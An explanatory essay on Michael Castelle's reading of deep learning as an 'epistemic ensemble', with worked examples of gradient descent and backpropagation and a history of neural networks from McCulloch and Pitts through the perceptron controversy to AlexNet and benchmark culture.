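# Michael Castelle's "Deep Learning as an Epistemic Ensemble" and the genealogy of neural networks

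## The 2018 essay and its idea of deep learning

Michael Castelle, a sociologist at the University of Warwick in England, published the essay "Deep Learning as an Epistemic Ensemble" in September 2018. Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that trains neural networks with many layers. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. Each connection has a weight, which sets its strength, and training gradually changes the weights until the program's outputs come close to the right answers in a large set of examples. Such systems translate text, label photographs and write chatbot replies. According to a one-line description of the essay, Castelle reads deep learning as an ensemble of techniques, practices and institutions that produce knowledge together, rather than as a single method.

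That description is second-hand. Searches by title, author and likely phrases find the essay's listing but not its full text. The description is adequate for the general thesis, but it does not specify which institutions Castelle has in mind, how he argues for the links between them or which theorists he draws on.

The essay was published as the first part of a longer discussion that grew out of talks in 2018. Castelle lists it under "Essays" on his Warwick staff page, *Michael Castelle*, separately from his journal articles and conference papers. It is next to a companion piece on generative networks from the same month.

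Castelle has a bachelor's degree in computer science from Brown University, a doctorate in sociology from the University of Chicago and a background in computational neuroscience. He has also worked as a software developer on projects including online music sales, 3D animation and multiplayer games. His 2017 dissertation on databases covers the years 1970 to 2000 and follows the software behind today's online marketplaces, including systems that process transactions as they arrive and the "middleware" that carries messages between programs. With three co-authors, he also wrote about regulation and the origins of electronic financial markets.

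That could easily lead someone to the idea of an ensemble. In a database, a transaction is a group of operations that either all take effect or all fail, so that money never leaves one account without reaching another. A transaction is also a deal between two parties, with rules about who may make it and what happens if it goes wrong. Anyone who studies only the software or only the deal misses half of it. Castelle has continued to study the technical and social sides together, most recently in *Language machines* (Lamoureaux, Castelle and Weichselbraun, 2026), an introduction to a journal issue on the linguistic anthropology of large language models.

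### What training does

Whether deep learning is one method depends partly on how it works. Each unit in a neural network multiplies its input numbers by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. A layer is a group of units that receive the same inputs, and its outputs become the inputs of the next layer. "Deep" refers to the number of layers. Stacking layers would be pointless without the simple function, because two layers that only multiplied and added could do no more than one, just as multiplying by 3 and then by 2 is the same as multiplying by 6.

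The weights come from training data, usually pairs of an input and the output that somebody has decided is correct for it, such as a website comment and the label "offensive". Castelle (2018), in *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification*, a conference paper from the month after the essay, likens the process to stimulus and response in behaviourist psychology. The program receives an example and responds, and the distance between its response and the true value determines how the weights change.

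Gradient descent is the procedure that makes the change, and a network with a single weight can illustrate it. The network multiplies its input x by its weight w, so its prediction is wx. If the only training example has an input of 2 and a target of 4, the right weight is 2, but training starts from a guess, such as w = 1.

- The prediction is 1 × 2 = 2, which is 2 short of the target. Squaring the difference gives an error of 4.
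- The gradient is the rate at which the error changes as w grows. Here it is 2 × (wx − 4) × x = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means that a larger w would give a smaller error.
- The new weight is the old weight minus the gradient times a step size that the programmer picks. With a step size of 0.1 that is 1 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.8.
- The new prediction is 3.6 and the new error is 0.4² = 0.16.

A second step takes w to 1.96 and the error to 0.0064. Training a large network means repeating such steps many times, adjusting a very large number of weights at once, usually with a batch of examples for each step.

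In a network with several layers, a weight near the input affects the error only through the layers after it. Backpropagation calculates each weight's effect on the error by working backward from the output and multiplying rates of change. If a second weight v follows the first, the prediction is v × w × x. With both weights starting at 1, the prediction is again 2 and the error is again 4. At the output, the error changes at a rate of −4 for each unit of change in the prediction. The gradient for v is −4 times the number that v multiplies, which is 2, giving −8. The gradient for w is −4 times v times x, which is also −8.

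With the same step size as before, which cut the error 25-fold when there was one weight, both weights move to 1.8, the prediction jumps to 6.48, and the error rises from 4 to about 6.15. If the step size is halved to 0.05, both weights move to 1.4, the prediction becomes 3.92, and the error falls to 0.0064. Anyone can calculate a good step size in advance for an example this simple, but in a real network practitioners mostly have to find one by trial and error.

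### Two meanings of "ensemble"

Machine learning readers are likely to misread Castelle's title because "epistemic" and "ensemble" already have technical meanings in their field. In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models whose predictions are combined. *Deep Ensembles as Approximate Bayesian Inference* describes the version for neural networks, which involves training the same network several times and averaging the results. If five training runs from different starting weights predict 3.7, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3, the ensemble's prediction is 4.0.

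The word "epistemic" appears in the same technical literature. Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, divide the uncertainty in a prediction into an irreducible ("aleatoric") part, like the roll of a die, and an epistemic part, which more data or a better model could remove. Practitioners often estimate the epistemic part with deep ensembles, since retrained copies of a model tend to disagree where the data don't determine the answer.

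Castelle uses "epistemic" in its general sense, "to do with knowledge", and "ensemble" in a sense closer to the musical one. His ensemble is made up of techniques, practices and institutions that differ in kind, so losing one may stop the whole, whereas the members of a deep ensemble are near-copies of each other and dropping one of the five changes little. A training algorithm, for example, needs labelled examples on which to reduce the error. Even with those examples, researchers need an agreed way to score the results to tell whose network is better.

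On the ensemble view, the people who chose the categories, wrote the labels, tuned the settings and picked the test helped to determine, along with the algorithm, what the finished system gets right. Its knowledge therefore comes partly from them. The single-method view credits the algorithm with producing a working classifier and treats everything else as supporting work.

### One algorithm and a lot of craft

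The closest later statement of the idea is in the introduction to *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*, a collection Castelle edited with Jonathan Roberge. Roberge and Castelle (2020) describe deep learning as having one central algorithm, gradient descent, surrounded by practical tricks and settings that people learn by experience. The book came out more than two years after the essay, with a copyright date of 2021, so it is evidence of Castelle's later thinking and not of what he wrote in 2018.

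This picture is more modest than "not one method", and probably more accurate. Deep learning does have a central method, gradient descent, a form of which the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy published in 1847. But the algorithm doesn't determine the number of layers, the size of the steps or when to stop.

Castelle's experiments from 2018 show how much this leaves the practitioner to decide. For the paper on abusive language, Castelle trained two ordinary kinds of network to sort online comments into offensive and normal ones. The convolutional network, which looks for short local patterns such as a swear word or a slur, had two convolutional layers followed by two further layers of 128 and 64 units. It used a vocabulary of 30,000 words and a limit of 100 words or word-like pieces per comment. The recurrent network, which processes a comment in sequence, had a layer of 80 units. Both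 trained on 512 examples at a time and went over the whole dataset at most ten times.

Both networks also used "early stopping", which ends training once the results on examples outside the training data no longer improve. The recurrent network also used "dropout", which switched off a random fifth of certain values at each training step so that the network couldn't depend on any one of them. The two networks used different variants of gradient descent. Castelle tuned the settings by hand, which is itself a craft. For one dataset he trained on 150,571 comments, used 6,000 others to compare settings and kept a further 3,000 for the final score, because scoring a network on the comments used to choose its settings would overstate its performance.

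None of these numbers follows from gradient descent. Many are conventions that newcomers pick up from other people's code. Most practitioners would recognise them as sensible, but the justification is mostly that they have tended to work.

A remark by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted by Campolo and Crawford (2020), helps explain why deep learning relies so much on experience. Russell told an interviewer in 2018 that something about images and speech makes it relatively easy for a deep network to learn a good predictor from them, but that why this happens was "still anyone's guess". If no theory predicts which network will work on which data, people have to find out by trying, and those who have tried more will know more. The remark therefore supports the craft account quite directly, but it gives less support to the wider ensemble thesis, since a method can lack a theory without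 depending on institutions.

The craft hasn't gone away as the field has grown. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a researcher with more than 25 years in machine learning describes much of their work as turning the field's "best practices" into something biologists can use. The examples are how to design a good training dataset and how to evaluate whether a method is working. Biologists evidently don't get these skills along with the algorithm, which is what one would expect from Roberge and Castelle's account. But if researchers can package the skills so that biologists no longer need a specialist, some of the craft is knowledge that nobody had yet written down, and the part that depends on long experience may be shrinking.

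The craft account also covers only part of the thesis in the essay's title, that deep learning is an epistemic ensemble. Tricks and settings cover the techniques and practices but leave out the institutions. In principle, one very experienced programmer could know the whole craft without being an ensemble.

### The objection that everything is an ensemble

A sceptic can reply that "techniques, practices and institutions working together" describes any technology, so it can't explain what is particular about deep learning. A bicycle depends on roads, tyre factories, repair shops and people who have learned to balance, but calling it an ensemble teaches us nothing about bicycles.

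The objection is right about the phrase alone. To be informative, the thesis has to specify a part other than the algorithm and show that changing that part, with the algorithm held fixed, changes the result. To justify the word "epistemic", it also has to show that the part affects what counts as a correct answer, not only the system's speed or running cost.

The experiments on abusive language come close to such a test, although Castelle designed them for another purpose. He trained the same two designs on comments from several sources. The recurrent network found 76% of the offensive comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages but 22% of those from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, even though it had about ten times as many training examples from Stack Overflow. The convolutional network found 76% and 19%.

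The Wikipedia labels came from paid or volunteer raters who judged each comment on its own, whereas the Stack Overflow labels came from users who flagged comments in the middle of a conversation. Castelle took 100 flagged comments that the networks had missed and showed them to three people without the surrounding conversation. At least two of the three found the comment offensive in only 11 cases. On most of these comments, then, the networks' classifications matched the judgments of people who saw the same text. The users' flags had depended on the surrounding conversation, which the data did not include.

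The comparison is imperfect because the two sites differ in more than their labelling. Offensive comments were also rarer in the Stack Overflow data (3.8% against 10.2%), which makes them harder to find. Castelle argues that rarity can't explain the gap because both datasets are lopsided, but the Stack Overflow data is more lopsided, and that may well explain some of the gap. The check with the three readers is stronger evidence. It traces much of the failure to how a community of users produced the labels, a problem that a more thorough search for step sizes would not have fixed.

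A result like this shows that a part matters, but not how people keep the parts working together from day to day. Learning that requires watching them work. *Pixels and Weights*, Engdahl's sociology dissertation from Lund University in Sweden, is a laboratory ethnography (a study based on observing scientists at work) of computer vision, the use of AI on images. It covers benchmark datasets (the shared test sets on which researchers compare models), model development, and what happens when people adapt a model to a new setting. Engdahl concludes that collective work makes these systems function. Evidence of this sort can fill in the list of parts, which is otherwise left to the theorist's choice.

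Another way to hold the algorithm fixed is to look at its history. If gradient descent were enough by itself, success should have followed soon after researchers learned to apply it to layered networks. If it needed the rest of the ensemble, researchers should have had the method for a long time and got comparatively little from it.

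## From cybernetics to connectionism, 1943 to the 1990s

Researchers were using gradient descent on single-layer networks by about 1960, and by 1986 backpropagation let them use it on networks with several layers. But neural networks came to dominate artificial intelligence only after 2012.

Computer scientists usually tell the history of neural networks in these decades as a rise, a winter and a return. Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) summarise this story in *Neural Networks*. It starts with a mathematical model of nerve cells in 1943 and moves on to machines that recognise patterns. It breaks off in 1969, when supporters of symbolic AI, which builds intelligence from explicit symbols and rules, rejected neural networks, and resumes in the 1980s on better computers. Those who tell it this way blame every setback on a shortage of computing power. Historians have since disputed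 the winter's cause and extent, and where the story should start.

### The logical neuron

Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist, and Walter Pitts, a self-taught logician, published their model of the neuron in 1943. The model neuron is either firing or silent. It adds up the signals from other neurons and fires if the total reaches a threshold, unless an inhibitory signal blocks it. With two incoming signals and a threshold of 1, it fires when at least one signal is on, which is the logical operation OR. With a threshold of 2 it needs both signals, which is AND. A neuron that fires by default and has one inhibitory input computes NOT. These three operations are enough to build any formula in propositional logic, so McCulloch and Pitts could treat the brain as a calculating machine.

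The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control, feedback and communication in animals and machines. But the paper included no procedure for learning, so somebody had to work out the wiring for each task.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at Cornell University, added learning with the perceptron, which he described in 1958. The machine changes the weights of its connections when it makes a mistake. Triple Ampersand's *Kernelled Connections* (2020) traces this error-driven approach to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, whose influence Rosenblatt acknowledged.

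The perceptron first ran as a program on an IBM computer in 1957. Rosenblatt's team later built it as a machine, the Mark I, with 400 light sensors in a 20-by-20 grid. Each of its 512 "association units" took signals from at most 40 sensors through largely random wiring. The association units then passed signals to eight response units. Only the weights of this last set of connections changed during learning, and electric motors adjusted them by turning dials.

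In a textbook version of the learning rule, a unit with two inputs outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. The number b acts as an adjustable threshold. If the unit outputs 0 when the answer is 1, the rule adds each input to its weight and adds 1 to b. If the unit outputs 1 when the answer is 0, the rule subtracts each input from its weight and subtracts 1 from b. For example, if the task is OR, w₁, w₂ and b all start at 0, and the unit goes through the cases 00, 01, 10 and 11 repeatedly in that order, it gets every case right after four corrections, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and b = 0.

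This isn't gradient descent, because the output of a threshold unit jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat everywhere else, so a tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change the error. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, avoided this problem by measuring the error on the weighted sum before the threshold, which changes smoothly. The resulting LMS algorithm was gradient descent for a single layer. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, reports that Widrow ran into trouble with neural network machines in the mid-1960s but did rather well when he applied the algorithm to antennas and telephone systems. This slightly supports the ensemble view, since the same algorithm did well or badly depending on what engineers wanted from it.

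### The XOR problem

In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two advocates of symbolic AI at MIT, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what such machines cannot do. The best-known example is XOR, or "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A single threshold unit would have to satisfy four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
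- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, or w₁ + w₂ + b > −b. Since b is zero or negative, −b is zero or positive, so w₁ + w₂ + b must be greater than 0. The fourth condition requires the opposite, so no weights satisfy all four conditions and training cannot find any.

A hidden layer, which sits between the inputs and the output, solves the problem. One hidden unit computes OR by firing when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 0.5. Another computes AND by firing when x₁ + x₂ exceeds 1.5. The output unit fires when OR minus AND exceeds 0.5.

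| x₁ | x₂ | OR | AND | OR − AND | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The Mark I had a middle layer of association units, but its wiring was fixed. Minsky and Papert's more general result covers such machines. It shows that computing parity, which is whether an odd number of inputs are on, requires at least one association unit that receives every input. XOR is the two-input case of parity. No association unit on the Mark I received more than a tenth of the inputs.

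It was already known that a layered network could compute XOR, since McCulloch and Pitts's neurons could, but getting such a network to learn was difficult. The perceptron rule requires a target output for each unit it trains, and training examples supply targets only for the output units. Minsky and Papert offered an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to many layers would be "sterile", though they allowed that someone might discover a "powerful convergence theorem".

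### How the controversy closed

Many readers took the book as a proof against all neural networks. Olazaran, a sociologist of science, argues that this conclusion was a social outcome and didn't follow from the mathematics. David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied in 1970 that the single-layer machine was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron".

By then there were few enthusiasts left. Widrow had moved to signal processing, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) had turned to robotics after its neural network money ran out in 1966. Rosenblatt was still working on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was meant to see a mouse, hear it squeak and say so aloud, but he couldn't get the money for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that the office had $40,000 or $50,000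 to offer when ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, could spend millions. ARPA had already chosen symbolic AI. Rosenblatt also lacked a security clearance because he had been involved in a peace movement during the Korean War. He died in a boating accident in 1971.

Symbolic AI researchers at the ARPA-funded centres also had privileged access to digital computers, which were improving fast. The early neural machines stored their weights as continuous physical quantities, a kind of analog technology that most customers were abandoning by about 1965.

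The timing is Olazaran's best evidence, because a book from 1969 can't have caused a retreat that was under way by 1966 (though its main arguments were already circulating). He is less convincing when he writes that there was nothing intrinsically superior in the critics' case. The critics had proofs about single-layer machines. Neither side had shown much about layered ones, but Rosenblatt's side was asking for money and had no good way to train them. Marshall Yovits, who had earlier handled Rosenblatt's funding at the Office of Naval Research, thought a large machine would have been "pointless" with the hardware of the day. He may have been defending his old agency's record, but he may also have been right. The lack of a training method would have had much the same effect as the lack of money, and it is hard to separate the two in the historical record.

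Participants' accounts of the book changed with the fortunes of the field. Minsky told an interviewer in 1981 that it had put a stop to papers on perceptrons. In 1988, when neural networks were back in favour, Papert complained that AI researchers had appropriated the book as proof that such networks were "universally bad". Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, treats these revised accounts as further evidence that the mathematics had always been open to more than one reading.

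### Pattern recognition in the meantime

In *Mechanized Significance and Machine Learning*, a chapter in the collection that Castelle edited with Roberge, Mendon-Plasek (2020) criticizes histories of "AI winters" for using neural networks as a proxy for all of machine learning. The perceptron's decline, even if described correctly, may therefore tell readers little about the wider field. He follows the engineers who worked on pattern recognition from 1955 through the 1970s, mainly on machines that read printed or handwritten characters.

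In 1955 Oliver Selfridge and Gerald Paul Dinneen, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, set out to make a computer distinguish the letter A from the letter O. Without being given a definition of an A, the program was to find measurements that separated images labelled A from images labelled O and that also worked on letters it had not processed before. Castelle's abusive-comment classifiers have the same basic set-up.

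Researchers had trouble judging their own results. In the late 1960s John Munson's group at SRI trained a system on hand-printed characters from 12 people and tested it on four others. It got 80% right. Munson doubted that anyone could compare such a figure with another laboratory's, since each used different data, scanning methods and definitions of success. The system used weighted sums of its measurements, as a perceptron does, even though SRI had supposedly given up on neural networks.

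C. K. Chow, at the computer company Burroughs, had proposed part of a solution in 1957. He borrowed from statistics the "loss function", which assigns a number to each kind of mistake according to how much harm it does. In Chow's example, reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. If the first mistake has a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 10, a machine that makes five of the first and one of the second has a total loss of 15. A machine that makes three of the second has a total loss of 30, so it is worse even though it makes half as many mistakes. By the mid-1970s the field had also settled on the distinction between supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, from unlabelled ones.

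These are parts of deep learning today. Gradient descent reduces a loss function, and a person has to decide what goes into it. Mendon-Plasek therefore has a strong case for continuity in how researchers framed problems, but a weaker one for continuity in working machines. As he notes, commercial reading machines in 1968 still compared each typed character with a stored template, and one engineer wrote that no customer had ever asked for a machine that taught itself to read. Neural networks did go through a winter, even if the neighbouring field was busy.

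### The return of layered networks

In 1986 the parallel distributed processing group, psychologists and computer scientists working with David Rumelhart and James McClelland, made backpropagation widely known. Their work revived connectionism, the tradition of explaining or building intelligence with networks of simple units. Paul Werbos had already described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis.

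The key technical change was to replace the threshold with a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the unit's weighted sum. When s rises from 0 to 0.1, the output rises from 0.5 to about 0.525. Because a small change in any weight now changes the error slightly, backpropagation can calculate corrections for the hidden units as well. A network can therefore learn to compute XOR without a designer supplying the OR and AND units.

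The curve could also make the earliest layers learn very slowly. Its slope is never more than 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies slopes together as it works backward, so across four layers the signal can shrink to 1/256 of its size unless large weights make up for it. In 1989 Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved that a layered network with enough units can approximate practically any function, but their proof did not show how to find the right weights.

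Funding had become easier for some researchers to find. In a chapter of the book by Dhaliwal and colleagues, Théo Lepage-Richer describes how the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding AI researchers across the country in 1982. They stayed at their own universities, were relieved of ordinary duties and had to collaborate. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of the 1986 work on backpropagation, went to Toronto under this scheme. In an early demonstration by Hinton and two colleagues, a network learned to associate 20 pairs of random ten-digit binary strings. The demonstration had no obvious practical use, and Rosenblatt's sponsors would probably have wanted one.

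Two further designs adapted layered networks to particular kinds of data. Yann LeCun's 1989 digit recogniser, LeNet, was convolutional, meaning that it applied the same weights at every position in the image. A detector for a short vertical stroke, for example, covers a patch of 5 by 5 pixels and so has 25 weights. Separate detectors for 64 positions would need 1,600 weights, and each would have to learn to recognise the stroke separately.

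Jeffrey Elman's recurrent network of 1990 processed sequences. At each step it copies the state of its hidden layer and feeds the copy back in with the next input, which gives it a memory of earlier inputs. In one test, Elman gave the network a long string of bits in which every third bit was the XOR of the two before it, and the network had to predict the next bit. The two networks that Castelle trained on abusive comments in 2018 descend from these two designs.

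### Rival ancestors

Critics of the standard history also disagree about where it should begin. Lepage-Richer goes back to Santiago Ramón y Cajal, the Spanish anatomist who argued in 1888 that the brain consists of separate cells. Ramón y Cajal had served as a medical officer in colonial Cuba, where he interpreted the social ranks as racial ones, and he later attributed differences in intelligence to the connections between neurons. In this account, McCulloch presented the 1943 model partly as a way to diagnose mental illness. He promised to explain schizophrenia by the same mechanisms, and so won funding in 1944 for a trial in which 25 patients received electroshocks three times a week.

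Lepage-Richer connects these episodes to Hinton's software through a way of experimenting that locates intelligence in a structure and discounts what the people involved know. McCulloch's model is directly linked to the trial, since one helped to fund the other. Colonial Cuba has a much looser link to backpropagation, based on a shared name and a broad idea about connections.

The philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli counts the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek among the ancestors of neural networks. In *The Sensory Order* (1952), which Rosenblatt cited, Hayek described the mind as a network of connections that sorts sensations into classes. Pasquinelli argues that this theory of mind has the same form as Hayek's theory of the market, in which prices combine knowledge that no single person has. The citation makes some influence likely, but the perceptron's learning rule does not depend on Hayek's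 ideas to work.

These historians mostly agree on the facts but differ over what later work must share with earlier work to count as its descendant. Olazaran traces a research camp and its resources, Pasquinelli a theory, Lepage-Richer a way of treating people, and Mendon-Plasek a way of posing problems. The continuity Mendon-Plasek describes is the easiest to check, because anyone can find the labelled examples and the loss function in a modern training program.

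### Rebuilding the networks

In October 2020 Castelle co-led a two-hour University of Cambridge tutorial, *A Feeling for the (Neural) Organism* (2020), in which participants ran and altered code for versions of the perceptron, the layered networks of 1986, LeNet and Elman's network. The tutorial left out the logical neuron of 1943, which makes sense for a class on training because that neuron has nothing to train.

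The title comes from Evelyn Fox Keller's biography of the geneticist Barbara McClintock, who knew the maize plants she studied individually. According to the announcement, a feeling for the networks can be "extremely useful" for qualitative research on the history of AI. This is sensible and fits Castelle's view of the field as largely a craft. Much of what these researchers knew never appeared in their papers, and a historian who has watched a network fail to learn is better placed to ask them about it.

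Rebuilding the early networks teaches more about technique than about the historical circumstances. A perceptron that trains instantly on a laptop gives little sense of a machine that filled a room with motors, or of research that was refused a grant. But anyone who tries XOR on the first network and then on the second can see what backpropagation added. After Elman's network of 1990, the next model on the list is AlexNet, an image recogniser from 2012, which also learned by backpropagation.

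## Why deep learning succeeded after 2012

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet contest by about 11 percentage points. Programs in the contest compete to name the object in a photograph. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto built AlexNet using a convolutional design more than 20 years old. Within a year or two, computer vision researchers had switched to deep networks. Explanations of this shift differ mainly over how much credit goes to the network, the images it learned from, the chips it ran on and the contest that ranked it.

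### The winning entry

The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of about 15 million labelled photographs in 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began working on it in 2007. She planned to have students choose and label the images, until she and her graduate student Jia Deng calculated that this would take more than 18 years. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the team cut this to two years by hiring workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

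Contestants trained their programs on 1.2 million of these images in 1,000 categories, and the organisers scored the entries on 150,000 others. The main score was top-5 error, the share of test images whose correct label was not among a program's five best guesses. If a program ranked "leopard" fourth for an image of a leopard, after three other cats, its answer counted as correct.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the 2012 paper with new opening and closing remarks, reports an error of 15.3% for AlexNet. The runner-up, which combined several classifiers built on hand-designed image features, had an error of 26.2%. The team reached 15.3% by averaging the predictions of seven networks, an ensemble in the machine learning sense. A single network, with an error of 18.2%, would still have won by 8 points.

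The basic network had 60 million weights and 650,000 units, in five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. It was trained on two graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once and that Nvidia had developed for video games. Training took five to six days and covered the training images about 90 times. Five of the seven networks in the winning entry had this design. The other two had a sixth convolutional layer and had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection.

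### What each choice added

Krizhevsky and colleagues also trained versions of the network without some of its features. The table gives most effects as changes in top-1 error, the share of images for which the network's first guess is wrong.

| Choice | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| Units that turn negative sums into zero, instead of S-shaped curves | A smaller network reached 25% training error six times faster |
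| Depth | Removing a middle layer raised top-1 error by about 2 points |
| More detectors, spread over two GPUs | Top-1 error 1.7 points lower than with half as many on one GPU |
| Making neighbouring detectors compete | 1.4 points lower |
| Random changes to the colour of training images | More than 1 point lower |
| Overlapping regions when summarising detector outputs | 0.4 points lower |
| Random crops and mirror images | No error figure; "substantial overfitting" without them |
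| Dropout | No error figure; "substantial overfitting" without it |

A network with 60 million weights trained on 1.2 million images is prone to overfitting, which means it learns the peculiarities of its training images and does badly on new ones. The team therefore trained it on random 224-by-224-pixel patches of each 256-by-256 image and on mirror images of those patches, which by their count gave 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of every photograph. They also used dropout, which switched off a random half of the units in two layers at each step.

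AlexNet had a top-1 error of 37.5% on the 2010 contest's images, compared with 45.7% for the best rival method published by then. None of the measured changes lowered the error by more than about a quarter of that 8.2-point lead. Adding the effects together would be misleading because the team measured each one with the other features in place, but the figures show that no single trick won the contest.

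The choices without an error figure may have mattered most. Without the random crops, the team would have had to use a much smaller network. The simpler units made training faster. If S-shaped units had slowed AlexNet as much as they slowed the smaller network they were tested on, a training run would have taken about a month, and two students with one pair of GPUs could have tried only a dozen designs in a year.

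These comparisons support an explanation that combines many techniques. They don't show whether institutions mattered, because none of them changed who labelled the images or how the contest scored the results. Nobody can test this by retraining AlexNet without Mechanical Turk or the contest and measuring the change in error.

### The parts on their own

The 2010 and 2011 contests are a rough substitute for the missing experiment, because they used the same kind of data but included no deep networks. Support vector machines, which separate two classes by finding the boundary with the widest margin, won both times, and the 2011 winner barely improved on 2010's. Li began to wonder whether the dataset was too much for most algorithms. A large dataset and a public ranking were therefore not enough to produce a large improvement.

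The network design was not enough on its own either. A 1998 version of LeCun's network had seven layers and 60,000 weights, a thousandth as many as AlexNet. Banks used his networks to read cheques, but researchers who tried neural networks on larger and more complex images got poor results. According to Understanding AI, no chip of the early 1990s could have trained a network of AlexNet's size, and collecting enough images would have been hugely expensive.

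In their 2017 remarks, Krizhevsky and colleagues call Li's dataset "the essential missing ingredient". That is fair if one takes the network and the GPUs for granted, as the network's designers naturally would. But the teams that entered support vector machines in 2010 already had the dataset and were missing something else.

The contest may also have helped by getting researchers to consider the result. In the same remarks, the winners recall that at around that time a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by LeCun and his collaborators because it used neural networks and so gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The contest scored entries on error, so that objection could not count against them. This is the winners' own account, though, and a lead of 11 points would probably have persuaded people without the contest, if more slowly.

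### Reviving an older programme

In *La revanche des neurones*, a French social history of AI, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) trace much of reviewers' low regard for neural networks to a dispute over mathematical guarantees. A support vector machine's error surface is convex, or shaped like a bowl, so going downhill always leads to the lowest error. Neural networks lack this guarantee because their error surfaces are not convex.

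The two-weight network used earlier to explain backpropagation shows the problem. It predicts v × w × x, with an input of 2 and a target of 4. The error is 0 when v = 2 and w = 1, and also when v = −2 and w = −1. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0, so the prediction is 0 and the error is 16. On a bowl-shaped error surface, a point halfway between two lowest points would be just as low. When both weights are 0, both gradients are also 0, so training that starts there never changes the weights.

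A researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues remembered opponents repeating "it's not convex" for years. In 2007, after the NIPS machine learning conference rejected their papers, the neural network researchers held their own session and bused participants to a Vancouver hotel. In a talk there about the fear of non-convex functions, LeCun argued that when a method works without a guarantee, the theory needs to change.

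This was hard to settle on small datasets, because support vector machines did about as well as neural networks and came with the guarantee. LeCun's early work on postal codes used 9,298 handwritten digits, and the later standard set had 60,000. On millions of images, support vector machines required too much computation, while GPUs could make backpropagation up to 70 times faster. Cardon and colleagues conclude that data and computing power allowed researchers to revive a programme from the days of cybernetics, in which a machine works out the rule from examples instead of being given it by a programmer.

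Vision researchers had spent years writing procedures to find edges and corners, and AlexNet learned its own. Cardon and colleagues don't think that this removed the human contribution, because researchers' ingenuity moved to designing the network. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that with enough data and computation "learning beats programming". Cardon and colleagues would say that the programming had moved from the features to the architecture, and the many choices behind AlexNet support this view.

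Their evidence for the dispute is vivid but narrow. It includes three anonymous interviews with French computer scientists who took part in the revival of neural networks, so the losing side appears mostly through its opponents' memories. One interviewee put the 2012 error rates at about 27% and 17%, which differ slightly from the published figures.

They also counted publications, comparing 65,522 on symbolic AI with 106,278 on connectionism. By this measure connectionism was clearly ahead from the mid-1990s, just as their interviewees' "colossal winter" was beginning. The search terms probably explain the mismatch. They would pick up papers by any engineer who used a neural network as a tool, and they leave out support vector machines, the main rival by then. The counts are good evidence that connectionism overtook symbolic AI, but they don't show when it overtook other kinds of machine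 learning.

### What benchmarks rewarded

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) put more weight on how the field judged its results. They interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including some of the officials who had introduced formal evaluation, and studied archives from the early decades of AI.

In their account, the important change came in the mid-1980s, when funders had lost patience with symbolic AI. Allen Sears, a programme manager at DARPA (formerly ARPA), proposed that researchers compete for grants by testing their programs on unseen data. The best score would win the money, and everyone would have to share their methods. In the first contest, on speech recognition in 1987, a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon competed against a statistical one from the company BBN. The statistical system won narrowly, then won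 easily the next year, when five more teams took part.

A benchmark of this kind rewards predictive accuracy and little else. Many machine learning papers of the 1990s included a learning curve, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples. On such a plot, a method that needs a million examples to do what another does with a thousand looks bad. Later papers mostly replaced the curve with a table of final scores, which doesn't show how many examples each method needed. Deep networks need a lot of data, are hard to interpret and come with few guarantees, so this kind of evaluation suited them unusually well.

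Koch and Peterson also analysed 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for five approaches to AI and used a statistical model to estimate when the publication rate for each changed. The number of papers on deep learning began to rise sharply in 2013. Output on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank.

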